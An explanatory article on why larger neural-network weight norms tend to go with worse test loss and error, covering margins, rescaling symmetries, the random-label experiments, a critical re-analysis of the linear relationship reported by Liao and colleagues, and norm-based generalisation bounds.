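# Why higher weight norms go with worse test error in neural networks, and the debate over implicit regularisation

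## What weight norms, margins and test error are

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, which can number in the millions. Training adjusts these weights until the predictions match the labels on a set of examples. A large network usually has many settings of the weights that fit every training example, but some do worse than others on new examples. Settings with larger weights often do worse. Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) found this pattern in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* when they measured size by multiplying the norms of the layers together.

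The pattern matters because of a wider argument about implicit regularisation. This is the tendency of the training algorithm itself to reach some solutions rather than others, without an added penalty. Explicit regularisation is a penalty or constraint that people add on purpose, most often weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fraction at each step. If the usual training algorithm tends to find small weights, and small weights go with good performance on new data, then the size of the weights might explain why neural networks work outside their training set. Critics dispute both premises.

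### Layers and norms

The simplest network for which the argument makes sense is a chain of matrices. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and between layers a function called ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With K layers the network computes

f(W; x) = W_K σ(W_{K−1} ⋯ σ(W_1 x)),

where x is the input and W stands for all the matrices together. The output is one score per class. With only two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a single number is enough, and its sign is the prediction. Training works by gradient descent: compute how a measure of badness, the loss, would change with each weight, then move all the weights a small step downhill. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with a few examples at a time.

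A weight norm is a single number that measures the size of a network's weights. Unless another norm is named, it means the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The Frobenius norm is the same quantity calculated for one matrix. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has Frobenius norm 5 and spectral norm 4.

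The product of norms is the norms of all the layers multiplied together, and it limits how much the output can change when the input changes. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, and each matrix multiplies it by at most its spectral norm. With five layers of spectral norm 2, the output therefore moves at most 32 times as far as the input. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) use the product of spectral norms as the network's Lipschitz constant, which is a cap on its rate of change. The product of Frobenius norms is also a valid cap, but a looser one, because a matrix's Frobenius norm is never smaller than its spectral norm.

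To calculate the path norm, we multiply the weights along each path through the network, where a path runs from one input through one neuron in each layer to one output. We then square each product, add up the squares and take the square root of the total. A deep network has too many paths to list, so Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, get the sum of squares by squaring every weight, feeding in an input of all ones and adding up the outputs.

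### Error, loss and scale

Test error is the share of new examples that a network misclassifies. Test loss is its average cross-entropy on them, which also depends on the network's confidence. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. The probabilities come from exponentiating each class's score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For two classes, cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))), where y is the label. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, or test loss minus training loss. For a network with no training errors, the gap in error equals the test error.

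Error and loss come apart because of a property of ReLU. For any positive c, σ(cz) = cσ(z), so a positive factor passes straight through. Write each matrix as its norm times a matrix of norm 1, W_k = ρ_k W̃_k. In a two-layer network,

W_2 σ(W_1 x) = ρ_2 W̃_2 σ(ρ_1 W̃_1 x) = ρ_1 ρ_2 W̃_2 σ(W̃_1 x),

and the same step, repeated layer by layer, gives the factorisation that Liao and colleagues start from:

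f(W; x) = (ρ_1 ρ_2 ⋯ ρ_K) · f(W̃; x).

The network equals a normalised network multiplied by the product of its layers' weight norms. The network here has no biases (constants that many networks add in each layer) except at the input. Because the product is positive and multiplies every score by the same amount, it changes the loss but not which score is highest.

Suppose a network misclassifies a test point labelled +1, giving it a normalised output of −0.1. If the product of the norms is 10, the output is −1 and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e), about 1.31. If the product is 50, the output is −5 and the loss is about 5.01. The point counts as one error in both cases. For a point classified correctly by the same margin, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.007. So when a network classifies all its training data correctly, scaling up its weights can bring the training loss towards zero while raising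 the loss on each misclassified test point. If one test point in ten is misclassified by this margin and the rest are correct by the same margin, the average test loss rises from 0.41 to 0.51 while the test error stays at 10%.

Something close to this happens in practice, except that the error can also improve. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network (the standard design for images) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the norm of the last layer grew from 13.6 to 27.54. Loss on held-out images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, even though error on the same images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

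*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits cross-entropy into refinement error, which reflects how well the network tells the classes apart, and calibration error, which reflects over- or underconfidence. A common way to correct miscalibration is to multiply the last layer by one well-chosen positive number, which doesn't change accuracy.

Overconfidence alone could explain a link between large norms and high test loss, but not a link between large norms and high test error, because the product of norms in a network of this kind does not affect which class it predicts. If networks with larger products make more mistakes, their normalised networks must also differ, and the norm is at best a sign of that difference.

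### Margins

It also matters when in training the norms are compared. Once a network makes no training errors, the only way to push cross-entropy closer to zero is to make the outputs larger, and the weights grow with them. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that the final norm mostly reflects how long the network was trained, and that comparing raw norms between networks trained by different methods is "meaningless". They suggest looking at the norm together with the margin.

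The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. In their experiments, Neyshabur and colleagues use the fifth percentile of the margins across the training set rather than the smallest margin, because a single odd example could determine the smallest.

A raw margin has the same defect as a raw norm, since doubling the last layer's weights doubles the margin. *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, a 2021 work, points out that if a theorem promised low test error whenever the training margins were large, regardless of the norm, one could multiply the weights by a million and "prove" perfect generalisation without changing a single prediction. The normalised margin avoids this problem by dividing the margin by the product of the norms. Where inputs differ in size,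 as they do between datasets, one also divides by input size. Bartlett and colleagues do this, and their divisor also includes a correction factor.

Suppose two networks both classify an example correctly with a margin of 5, but the product of norms is 50 for the first and 200 for the second. Their normalised margins are 0.1 and 0.025. In the two-class case, each normalised margin is a lower bound on how far the input must move before the prediction can flip, because the outputs change at most 50 and 200 times as fast as the input. The two networks have the same loss on this example, but the one with the larger norm has the smaller bound, which is the intuitive reason to expect it to do worse on new data. The bound describes the worst case, though, and the second network may be just as stable.

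### Two symmetries that make norms ambiguous

Networks with very different weights can compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many ways this happens, two of which cause most of the problems with weight norms.

One way to change the norm without changing the function is to move scale between ReLU layers. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and any bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Any positive number works in place of 10, so ordinary norms can be made arbitrarily large while the function stays the same, as *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) points out. The table shows a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The network computes 4 · max(0, x) in all three rows.

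| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Weight norm | Product of norms | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3.2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Both neurons rescaled by 10 | 10, 10 | 0.2, 0.2 | 14.1 | 4 | 2.8 |
| One neuron rescaled by 10 | 10, 1 | 0.2, 2 | 10.2 | 20.2 | 2.8 |

Rescaling a whole layer or a single neuron changes the weight norm, even when the network still computes the same function. The product of norms changes only when a single neuron is rescaled, and the path norm doesn't change in either case. Rescaling also affects gradient descent. *Path-SGD* (2015) describes two networks that compute the same function at first but very different ones after one gradient descent update.

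The other symmetry comes from normalisation layers, which most modern networks contain. Batch normalisation takes a neuron's output Xw for a batch of inputs X, subtracts its mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the weights w doubles Xw, its mean and its standard deviation, so the factor cancels without any change to another layer. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, shows that the same holds for weight normalisation and layer normalisation, though for layer normalisation only if the whole weight matrix is rescaled by the same factor. The norm of such a layer therefore has no effect on what the network computes, and even the path norm changes under this rescaling. Zhang and Louis base a test on this, constructing a training schedule that makes the weights grow as fast as one likes while the network computes the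 same function at every step as in an ordinary run. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights then becomes extremely large, while the test error is unaffected.

Real networks obey this second symmetry only approximately. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) lists what breaks it in transformers, the architecture behind current language models: biases, residual connections (which add a layer's input back to its output) and a last layer with no normalisation after it. Still, anyone who claims that norms explain test error has to specify which norm they mean and how they accounted for scale.

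### The random-label experiments

Researchers turned to norms because counting weights failed to explain how well networks perform on new data. Classical theory links good performance on new data to limited capacity, where capacity is the richness of the set of functions a learning method can choose from. One practical measure of capacity is the number of randomly labelled examples the method can fit. The standard theoretical measure, the VC dimension, grows with the number of weights in ReLU networks, so by this measure a network with many more weights than examples should perform poorly on new data.

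Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested the random-label version in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The network had 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 per image. With the true labels and no explicit regularisation, it reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. They then replaced every training label with a random one and retrained with the same architecture and settings. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy fell to 9.78%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

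Other networks and datasets gave similar results. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any tuning for the task. Networks could also fit images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share that were random, so they were learning whatever real signal remained and memorising the rest. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels.

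The two CIFAR-10 networks have the same number of weights, but one has a test error of 14% and the other 90%. So neither the number of weights nor any other quantity fixed by the architecture can explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues drew this conclusion for the VC dimension and for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a set can match random labels. If the set always contains a function that matches them, the complexity is at its maximum and the resulting bound on test error is trivial.

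Explicit regularisation improved test accuracy, but not by enough to support the classical account. Adding weight decay and randomly cropped training images raised CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but a small one given that random guessing would give 10%. Regularisation had a larger effect on ImageNet, where accuracy was 59.80% without any and 77.84% with all the regularisers. Even the lower figure is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

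The result surprised many people but is now textbook material. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, uses it to show that the ability to fit anything does not by itself explain generalisation, and lists norms and margins among the things an explanation must add. Neyshabur and colleagues had already described what a measure of this kind would need to do. The set of functions an architecture can compute may be enormous, but a subset, such as those with a norm below some limit, may be small enough for classical theory to work, provided that training on real data produces networks in that subset. A good measure should therefore be higher for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true ones, and it should fall when extra neurons improve test error. Among networks that fit the same training data perfectly, it should be higher for those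 that do worse on new data.

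## The experiments that found higher norms with higher test loss

### True labels against random labels

Neyshabur and colleagues trained a version of VGG, a convolutional image network, on subsets of CIFAR-10 of various sizes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. They used SGD without weight decay and continued until the training loss fell below 0.0001, by which time every network fitted its labels perfectly. Because batch normalisation makes raw norms arbitrary, they converted each trained network into an equivalent one without it. They then measured the product of Frobenius norms, the product of spectral norms and two versions of the path norm, each relative to the margin.

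They also predicted that, with random labels, the measures would grow almost in proportion to the number of training examples, because the other examples don't help a network predict a random label. With true labels, they expected an extra example to add little, since a network that has learned what a truck looks like already fits most new trucks.

All four measures were higher for random labels, and the gap widened as the training set grew. It widened most clearly for the product of Frobenius norms and for the path norm based on squared weights.

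This is an easy test, though, because a network trained on random labels has learned nothing useful. A measure could pass it and still fail to rank two networks that both work. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore also trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a "confusion set" of randomly labelled ones, which varied in size. Every network fitted all its training data, so they all had zero error on the same 10,000 images. Test error and the norms both rose with the size of the confusion set. However, networks with a larger confusion set also had more examples to fit, which could raise the norm by itself. *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020) also reports that the weight norm and the test error both increase with the share of random labels.

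### Equal training loss, different test loss

The networks in these comparisons had fitted different sets of labels. But in each of the main experiments by Liao and colleagues, the networks finished training on the same correctly labelled images, with the same architecture and settings, and differed only in their starting weights.

The first experiment used eight five-layer convolutional networks. Each trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a share of the labels shuffled, then for 80 epochs with the correct labels. The shuffled share ranged from zero to 100% across the networks. The comparison used the copy of each network, saved during training, whose training loss was closest to 0.006. Without this matching, differences in norm might only reflect how long each network had trained.

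All eight networks classified every training image correctly, but the more corrupted the pretraining labels were, the worse the network did on the test set. Test error ranged from 31% to 41%, and test loss from 1.6 to 3.2. The product of the layers' norms ranged from 4,000 to 11,000, and networks with a larger product had a higher test loss. The networks with the highest losses, around 3, classified about 60% of test images correctly but were often confident when they were wrong, so their losses were worse than the 2.30 that a network would get by giving all ten classes equal probability.

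The second experiment used no corrupted labels. Liao and colleagues drew the initial weights from a normal distribution and varied its standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.2. Larger initial weights led to higher test loss and test error, again with no training errors. The product of norms rose with the test loss. The training losses may not have matched as well as in the first experiment. Their plotted range is 0.025 to 0.075, although one extra network, trained on random labels for reference, could account for some of the spread.

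Both experiments gave the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in 100 classes. With corrupted pretraining, the products were between 24,000 and 42,000, test losses between 4 and 6, and test errors between 64% and 78%.

Liao and colleagues interpret the product of norms as a measure of capacity. They start by factoring a ReLU network into a product of norms and a normalised network. In the two-class case, a logistic loss of 0.006 on an example requires an output of about 5.1 in the right direction. If the product is 4,000, the normalised network has to output about 0.0013, but if the product is 11,000, it has to output only about 0.0005. So if two networks have equal training loss, the one with the larger product has a smaller normalised margin, which means it separates the classes less well for the size of its weights.

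They combine this with classical bounds that allow a larger gap between training and test loss as capacity grows, and conclude that the network with the larger product has the higher expected loss. This last step is weak because a higher upper bound on the loss doesn't imply a higher loss. *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers* (2021) states a later theorem more carefully, saying that for the same network and data, a smaller product gives a smaller upper bound on the expected error. Only the experiments suggest that the loss itself rises and falls with the bound.

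### The straight line after normalisation

The "surprising linear relationship" in the paper's title is a different finding. Liao and colleagues took their trained networks, divided each layer's weights by their norm, and recalculated the cross-entropy on the training and test sets. Before this step, training loss told them almost nothing about test loss. Afterwards, the points fell on a straight line. For a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 after various amounts of corrupted pretraining, the line was

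test loss = 0.836 × training loss + 0.377,

with an R² of 0.9998, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They found similar lines for other architectures and datasets, and for a different norm. They concluded that classical bounds are not only valid for deep networks but tight, and that this contradicts the title of the random-label paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They accept that the title holds for the ordinary, unnormalised loss.

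The fit is less impressive given how small the outputs of normalised networks are. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the score of the most likely class averaged 60.6 before normalisation and 0.027 afterwards. Liao and colleagues note this and explain that it puts every normalised loss close to ln 10, or 2.3026, the loss from giving ten classes equal probability. They add that the remaining differences are reproducible and far larger than rounding error. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that the small outputs also produce much of the linear fit.

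Let z₁, …, z₁₀ be the scores and z_c the score of the correct class. The cross-entropy is

loss = ln(e^(z₁) + ⋯ + e^(z₁₀)) − z_c.

When all the scores are close to zero, e^z is approximately 1 + z. The sum is then about 10 + (z₁ + ⋯ + z₁₀), and its logarithm is about ln 10 plus the average score z̄. So

loss ≈ ln 10 − (z_c − z̄).

We call z_c − z̄ the lead of the correct class. If the correct class scores 0.0267 and the other nine classes score zero, the exact loss is 2.27859 and the approximation gives 2.27856, an error of about a thousandth of the lead.

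After normalisation, the loss on the training set or the test set is ln 10 minus the average lead on that set. If the test lead is a fixed fraction s of the training lead, the points fall on a line of slope s through the point where both losses equal ln 10, so the line's intercept is (1 − s) × ln 10. The table compares this prediction with the seven lines that Liao and colleagues report.

| Networks | Slope | Reported intercept | Predicted intercept |
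|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted pretraining | 0.836 | 0.377 | 0.378 |
| The same, normalised by the sum of absolute weights | 0.8358 | 0.3783 | 0.3781 |
| CIFAR-10, default initial weights | 0.8117 | 0.4333 | 0.4336 |
| CIFAR-10, true labels only or random labels only | 0.9642 | 0.0844 | 0.0824 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted pretraining plus random labels only | 0.8789 | 0.2795 | 0.2788 |
| MNIST, varied initial weights | 1.0075 | −0.0174 | −0.0173 |
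| MNIST, with random labels added | 1.0083 | −0.0191 | −0.0191 |

The intercepts run from −0.02 to 0.43, but each can be calculated from its slope to within 0.002. This undermines one argument that the bound is tight. The intercept of 0.0844, which Liao and colleagues cite as evidence that the bound allows only a small gap, is more than four times the entire range of normalised losses in that experiment (2.286 to 2.304). A network that gave every class a score of zero would have identical training and test losses, even though it couldn't tell the classes apart.

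The high R² also doesn't mean much by itself. Normalisation divides each network's training lead and test lead by the same number, the product of its norms, and dividing two unrelated quantities by a third that varies widely is enough to make them correlated. For example, four networks might have products of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, training leads of 10 each, and test leads of 7, 6, 6 and 7. The training leads are identical, so they can't predict which network will do better on the test set. After normalisation, the training leads are 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.00125, the test leads are 0.007, 0.003, 0.0015 and 0.0009, and the R² is 0.993.

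The results for default initial weights fit this explanation. Those networks had no corrupted pretraining and probably differed less in norm. Their R² was lower, at 0.966, but their typical distance from the line was almost the same (0.00006 against 0.00005).

The clearest case is the networks trained only on random labels, which have no training errors but are at chance on the test set. Their average test lead should be about zero, whatever their training lead is, so they should be far from a line on which the test lead is 96% of the training lead. Yet Liao and colleagues report an R² of 0.9999 with these networks included, and call the closeness of the networks' training and test losses "quite surprising". It is less surprising because both losses are within a few thousandths of ln 10. The line also runs through just two clusters of points, one for true labels and one for random labels,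 and a line through two tight clusters always fits well.

The line is still informative. Its slope of 0.836 means that the correct class's average lead on test images was about 84% of its lead on training images. The R² of 0.9998 is higher than division alone would guarantee, so this fraction must have been fairly stable across levels of corruption. But among networks with equal training loss before normalisation, the normalised training loss is largely the product of norms in another form. If the original leads are about the same, the normalised lead is that common value divided by the product. The line is therefore not further independent evidence that small norms go with good performance.

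### Test loss and test error

Liao and colleagues mostly plot test loss against the product of norms. The only plot of test error against that product comes from the three-layer network, which had 154,464 weights and no batch normalisation. It was pretrained on corrupted labels, then trained on correct ones until the training loss was within 0.0001 of 0.0044. Test error rose from roughly 40% to roughly 50% as the product increased, on an axis that runs to 30,000. This is the paper's best-controlled result on how often networks make mistakes, as opposed to how confident they are, but it covers one small architecture, one dataset and one way of producing networks that generalise poorly.

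The other experiments give indirect support. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test error and the product of norms rose with the corruption of the pretraining labels and with the size of the initial weights. Liao and colleagues also plot test error against normalised training loss and find that the two roughly increase together.

Cross-entropy gives an upper bound on the error, so a low enough loss guarantees a low error. There is no bound in the other direction, so a network with a lower loss may still make more mistakes. *Classical generalization bounds are surprisingly tight for Deep Networks* (2018) changed its wording to reflect this. Its first version said that the network with the higher product has the highest expected error. A version from two weeks later replaced "error" with "loss".

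### Is the variation artificial?

Liao and colleagues pretrained networks on shuffled labels because ordinary training runs differ too little in test performance to show much. But nobody pretrains image classifiers this way in practice, and a pattern among these networks might not hold among ordinary ones. A network that has spent 30 epochs memorising shuffled labels may retain some of what it memorised, which could raise both the norm and the test error even if the norm has no effect on the error.

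The damage from corrupted labels is easy to reproduce. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), a network trained on random labels and then on true ones reached zero training loss but only 48% test accuracy. However, Liu and Papailiopoulos (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, found that pretraining on random labels leads SGD to poor solutions without explicit regularisation but does no harm with it. The corrupted-label experiments therefore apply mainly to unregularised training.

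Liao and colleagues answer the objection with a second experiment, in which the network never sees a wrong label and higher norms still go with higher test loss. This rules out leftover memorisation as the only cause. The variation in norms is still artificial, because an initial standard deviation of 0.2 is several times what common initialisation rules would give for layers of this size, and networks that start with large weights tend to finish with them. Batch normalisation adds another complication, because the main effect of larger initial weights in a batch-normalised layer is that each training step changes the weights by a smaller proportion. The networks with large norms may have done worse because they learned differently, with the norm as a by-product.

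Two of Liao's co-authors later tested the idea on a larger scale with new colleagues, and looked at test error. In *Distribution of Classification Margins*, Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021) trained 100 convolutional networks to tell cars from birds in CIFAR-10. The standard deviation of the initial weights ran from 0.01 to 0.05, a much narrower range than before. They divided each training example's margin by the product of norms, then computed the area under the curve of sorted normalised margins. When they put the networks into ten groups by this area, the groups with larger areas, and so generally larger normalised margins, had lower average test error. The averages don't show how well the measure would rank individual networks, and, as before, only the initial scale varied.

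## The view that weight norms measure capacity

Larger norms could go with worse performance because large weights let a network compute more functions, including functions that only memorise the training set. This explanation is older than deep learning, and Peter Bartlett argued in the title of a 1996 paper, and at length in a 1998 article, that the size of the weights matters more for generalisation than the size of the network. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) cites the 1998 article for the point that bounds based on the magnitude of the weights can depend less on a network's width. If this view is right, a network with far more weights than training examples can still have low capacity, as long as the weights are small.

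### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the argument is a theorem with a short proof. Take m training inputs x_1, …, x_m and toss a coin for each one to get a random label ε_i, either +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of a set of functions F is

R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/m) Σ ε_i f(x_i) ],

where E is the average over the coin tosses. The complexity is high if, for most random labellings, the set contains a function whose outputs agree with the labels. A single function has complexity zero. A set that can output the right label for every labelling has a complexity of at least 1.

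Now let F be the linear functions w · x whose weight vector has length at most M, and suppose no input is longer than B. For any one set of coin tosses, Σ ε_i (w · x_i) equals w · (Σ ε_i x_i). This is largest when w has length M and points in the same direction as Σ ε_i x_i. So

R(F) = (M/m) E‖Σ ε_i x_i‖ ≤ (M/m) √(E‖Σ ε_i x_i‖²) = (M/m) √(Σ ‖x_i‖²) ≤ MB/√m.

The second equality holds because the coin tosses are independent, so the products of different terms average to zero. The sum behaves like a random walk, which after m steps has moved about √m rather than m.

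The bound does not depend on the number of weights. With M = 10, B = 1 and 10,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.1, whether the classifier has ten weights or ten million. Doubling the size of every weight doubles the bound, and it then takes four times as many examples to return it to 0.1.

A standard result, which Bartlett and colleagues also use, turns complexity into a guarantee about test error. For two classes and any chosen margin γ, it is very likely that every function in F satisfies

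test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2R(F)/γ + (a term of order 1/√m).

The margin is in the denominator because the proof replaces the error count with a penalty that falls steadily from 1 at margin zero to 0 at margin γ. It does this because the error count jumps between 0 and 1 at the decision boundary, so a tiny change in the output can flip it. The penalty's steepness is 1/γ, so a smaller γ makes the penalty more sensitive to the output and the bound larger.

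The guarantee covers every function in the set at once, so it also covers whichever one the training algorithm returns. Theorists call this uniform convergence, and nearly all the bounds in this section rely on it.

### Peeling off the layers

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, extended the argument to ReLU networks by removing one layer at a time. Suppose that the network has K layers and that layer k has a Frobenius norm of at most M_k. The last layer is linear in the output of the layer below, so the linear argument applies to it and brings out a factor of M_K. What remains is the ReLU function σ applied to h, a network with one layer fewer. Removing σ costs a factor of at most 2, because ReLU never increases the distance between two points. In symbols,

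E max |Σ ε_i W_K σ(h(x_i))| ≤ M_K · E max ‖Σ ε_i σ(h(x_i))‖ ≤ 2M_K · E max ‖Σ ε_i h(x_i)‖.

The network h ends in a weight matrix of its own, so the same steps apply again. A hidden layer has many neurons among which to divide its norm, but the worst case puts all of it on a single neuron. Extra neurons therefore don't raise the bound. After K rounds only the inputs are left, and

R ≤ 2^K · (M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_K) · B/√m.

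This bound has the same form as the linear one, with the product of norms in place of the length of the weight vector. *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the same steps to convolutional networks, in which each neuron has only a few inputs.

The factor 2^K is a nuisance, since it exceeds a million for 20 layers even if every norm is 1. Golowich and colleagues shrink it by peeling inside an exponential. They bound the complexity by (1/λ) ln E max exp(λ Σ ε_i f(x_i)), where λ is any positive number. Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but now inside the logarithm, and ln(2^K) is only K ln 2. The best choice of λ gives

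R ≤ (√(2K ln 2) + 1) · (M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_K) · B/√m.

For 20 layers the depth factor is now 6.3. They also show that depth need not matter in some cases. For example, a network with one neuron per layer is a linear function followed by ReLU, however many layers it has. Their depth-free bound for general networks shrinks more slowly, as 1/m^(1/4) rather than 1/m^(1/2), and requires the product of norms to stay bounded as layers are added. They call this requirement "quite restrictive in practice", since the product over K layers is at least 2^K if every layer has a norm of 2 or more. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) improves the bound further. Its version depends on depth only if the spectral and Frobenius norms are nearly equal in almost all the early layers.

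The product of the norms is harder to remove. Golowich and colleagues prove that networks with these norm limits can have a complexity of order (M_1 ⋯ M_K) · B/√m, so any bound based only on these norms must include the product. If only the spectral norms are limited, the complexity can also grow with the square root of the width. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, object that the examples behind lower bounds of this type show how large the outputs can get, rather than how rich the set of functions is.

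### From weight decay to memorisation

Weight decay acts on the sum of squared weights, but the bound contains a product. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro connect the two. An average is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean, so

‖W_1‖² + ⋯ + ‖W_K‖² ≥ K · (‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_K‖)^(2/K),

with equality when all the layers have the same norm. In a ReLU network one can always equalise the layers by moving scale between them. The smallest weight norm that can compute a given function therefore determines the smallest product, and the other way round. A weight norm of 10 in a five-layer network limits the product to about 1,800. A weight norm of 20 allows 57,000. Capacity as measured by the product thus rises very steeply with the weight norm in a deep network, and Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro prove that some exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable.

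They also show that a large norm makes memorisation possible. They construct a two-layer network that can fit any labels on the m = 2^D corners of a D-dimensional cube. Each corner has its own hidden neuron, which is active only at that corner and has an outgoing weight equal to the corner's label. The product of norms is at most m log₂ m, or about 10,000 for 1,024 corners. The bound of Golowich and colleagues implies that two-layer networks with a product below about 3.8 cannot fit every labelling of these corners with a margin of 1. The product needed to fit every labelling therefore lies between these two figures. This is the best argument for the capacity view because it shows that the norm limits what a network can memorise even when the number of neurons is unlimited, though it doesn't show that a network with a large norm has used it to memorise.

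### The spectrally normalised margin bound

The best-known bound for deep networks is the one by Bartlett and colleagues. It holds for any number of classes:

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( (‖X‖/m) · S · ln(h) / γ ) + (a term of order 1/√m),

where Õ hides constants and further logarithms. S is what they call the spectral complexity:

S = (s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_K) · [ (r_1/s_1)^(2/3) + ⋯ + (r_K/s_K)^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

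| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| γ | The margin, which one can choose after training |
| ‖X‖/m | The size of the inputs: the square root of the sum of their squared lengths, divided by m. It is at most B/√m |
| s_1 ⋯ s_K | The product of the layers' spectral norms |
| r_k | The distance of layer k from a reference matrix fixed in advance, found by adding up the distances for each neuron's incoming weights |
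| h | The largest number of neurons in a layer, or the number of inputs if that is larger |

Bartlett and colleagues approximate each weight matrix by one from a finite list, rather than peeling off layers, and count how long the lists have to be. Each layer can multiply the approximation error from earlier layers by up to its own spectral norm, which is why the bound contains a product of spectral norms. Networks with large spectral norms therefore need finer approximations and longer lists.

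The expression in square brackets is the correction factor. If the reference matrix is zero, r_k/s_k is 1 when a single neuron holds all of a layer's weight, and 1,000 when the layer is a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix. Golowich and colleagues point out that with a zero reference each ratio is at least 1, so the correction is at least K^(3/2), or about 11 for five layers. A different reference matrix can make the correction smaller. Bartlett and colleagues suggest using the identity matrix for a residual network, so that only departures from the identity count.

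If the reference matrices are zero, dividing by the margin also makes the bound independent of the last layer's scale, like the normalised margin. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with no explicit regularisation. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but the product divided by the margin fell.

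Bartlett and colleagues then compared datasets by the normalised margins of the training images. The margins were largest for MNIST, smaller for CIFAR-10, and smaller still for CIFAR-10 with random labels. The bound suggests this order, though later experiments reverse orderings of this kind. CIFAR-100 with its true labels had margins about as small as CIFAR-10 with random ones, which they consider consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100. But only the network trained on true labels has learned something about new images, and the margins don't reflect this important difference. Adding weight decay did not visibly change the margins.

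The bounds are also far too large. A five-layer network might have a product of Frobenius norms of 4,000, the low end of the range in Liao and colleagues' first experiment. With inputs of length 1, a margin of 5 and 50,000 examples, Golowich and colleagues' bound on the complexity, divided by the margin, is 13. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a value of 13 guarantees nothing, and theorists call such a bound vacuous. The practical value of these bounds therefore depends on whether they rank networks correctly, which researchers have since tested on large collections of networks.

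### Counting non-zero weights

Products of norms grow quickly because every layer multiplies the total. If each of 20 layers has a spectral norm of 1.5, the product is over 3,000. Nong and Ledent avoid much of this growth by using sparsity, the tendency of trained networks to rely on only some of their weights. They split each weight matrix into a few large entries, which they count, and many small entries, whose size they measure. If most of the weights are exactly zero, their bound on the generalisation gap is, up to logarithms and smaller terms,

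√( K × (number of non-zero weights) / m ).

The product of norms now enters the bound only through logarithms. Even so, the bound can't be below 1 unless the number of non-zero weights times the number of layers is smaller than the number of examples. Nong and Ledent tested it on CIFAR-10 with networks that had three convolutional layers and five fully connected ones. It was much tighter than a bound that counts every weight, but they acknowledge that it remains vacuous for large, deep networks. They trained the networks with a penalty that encourages sparsity, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces enough sparsity.

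Sparsity is also the key to a recent theorem that connects the weight norm directly to simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers over and over and extend their working memory at each step. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and lies below a fixed maximum. Let C be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function and θ the weights of a network that computes it. Musat proves that, as C grows,

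(smallest possible ‖θ‖²)/δ² ~ C / log₂ C,

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The functions have to be ones that a computer can evaluate for every input. The theorem also covers other norms, with the power 2 replaced by p.

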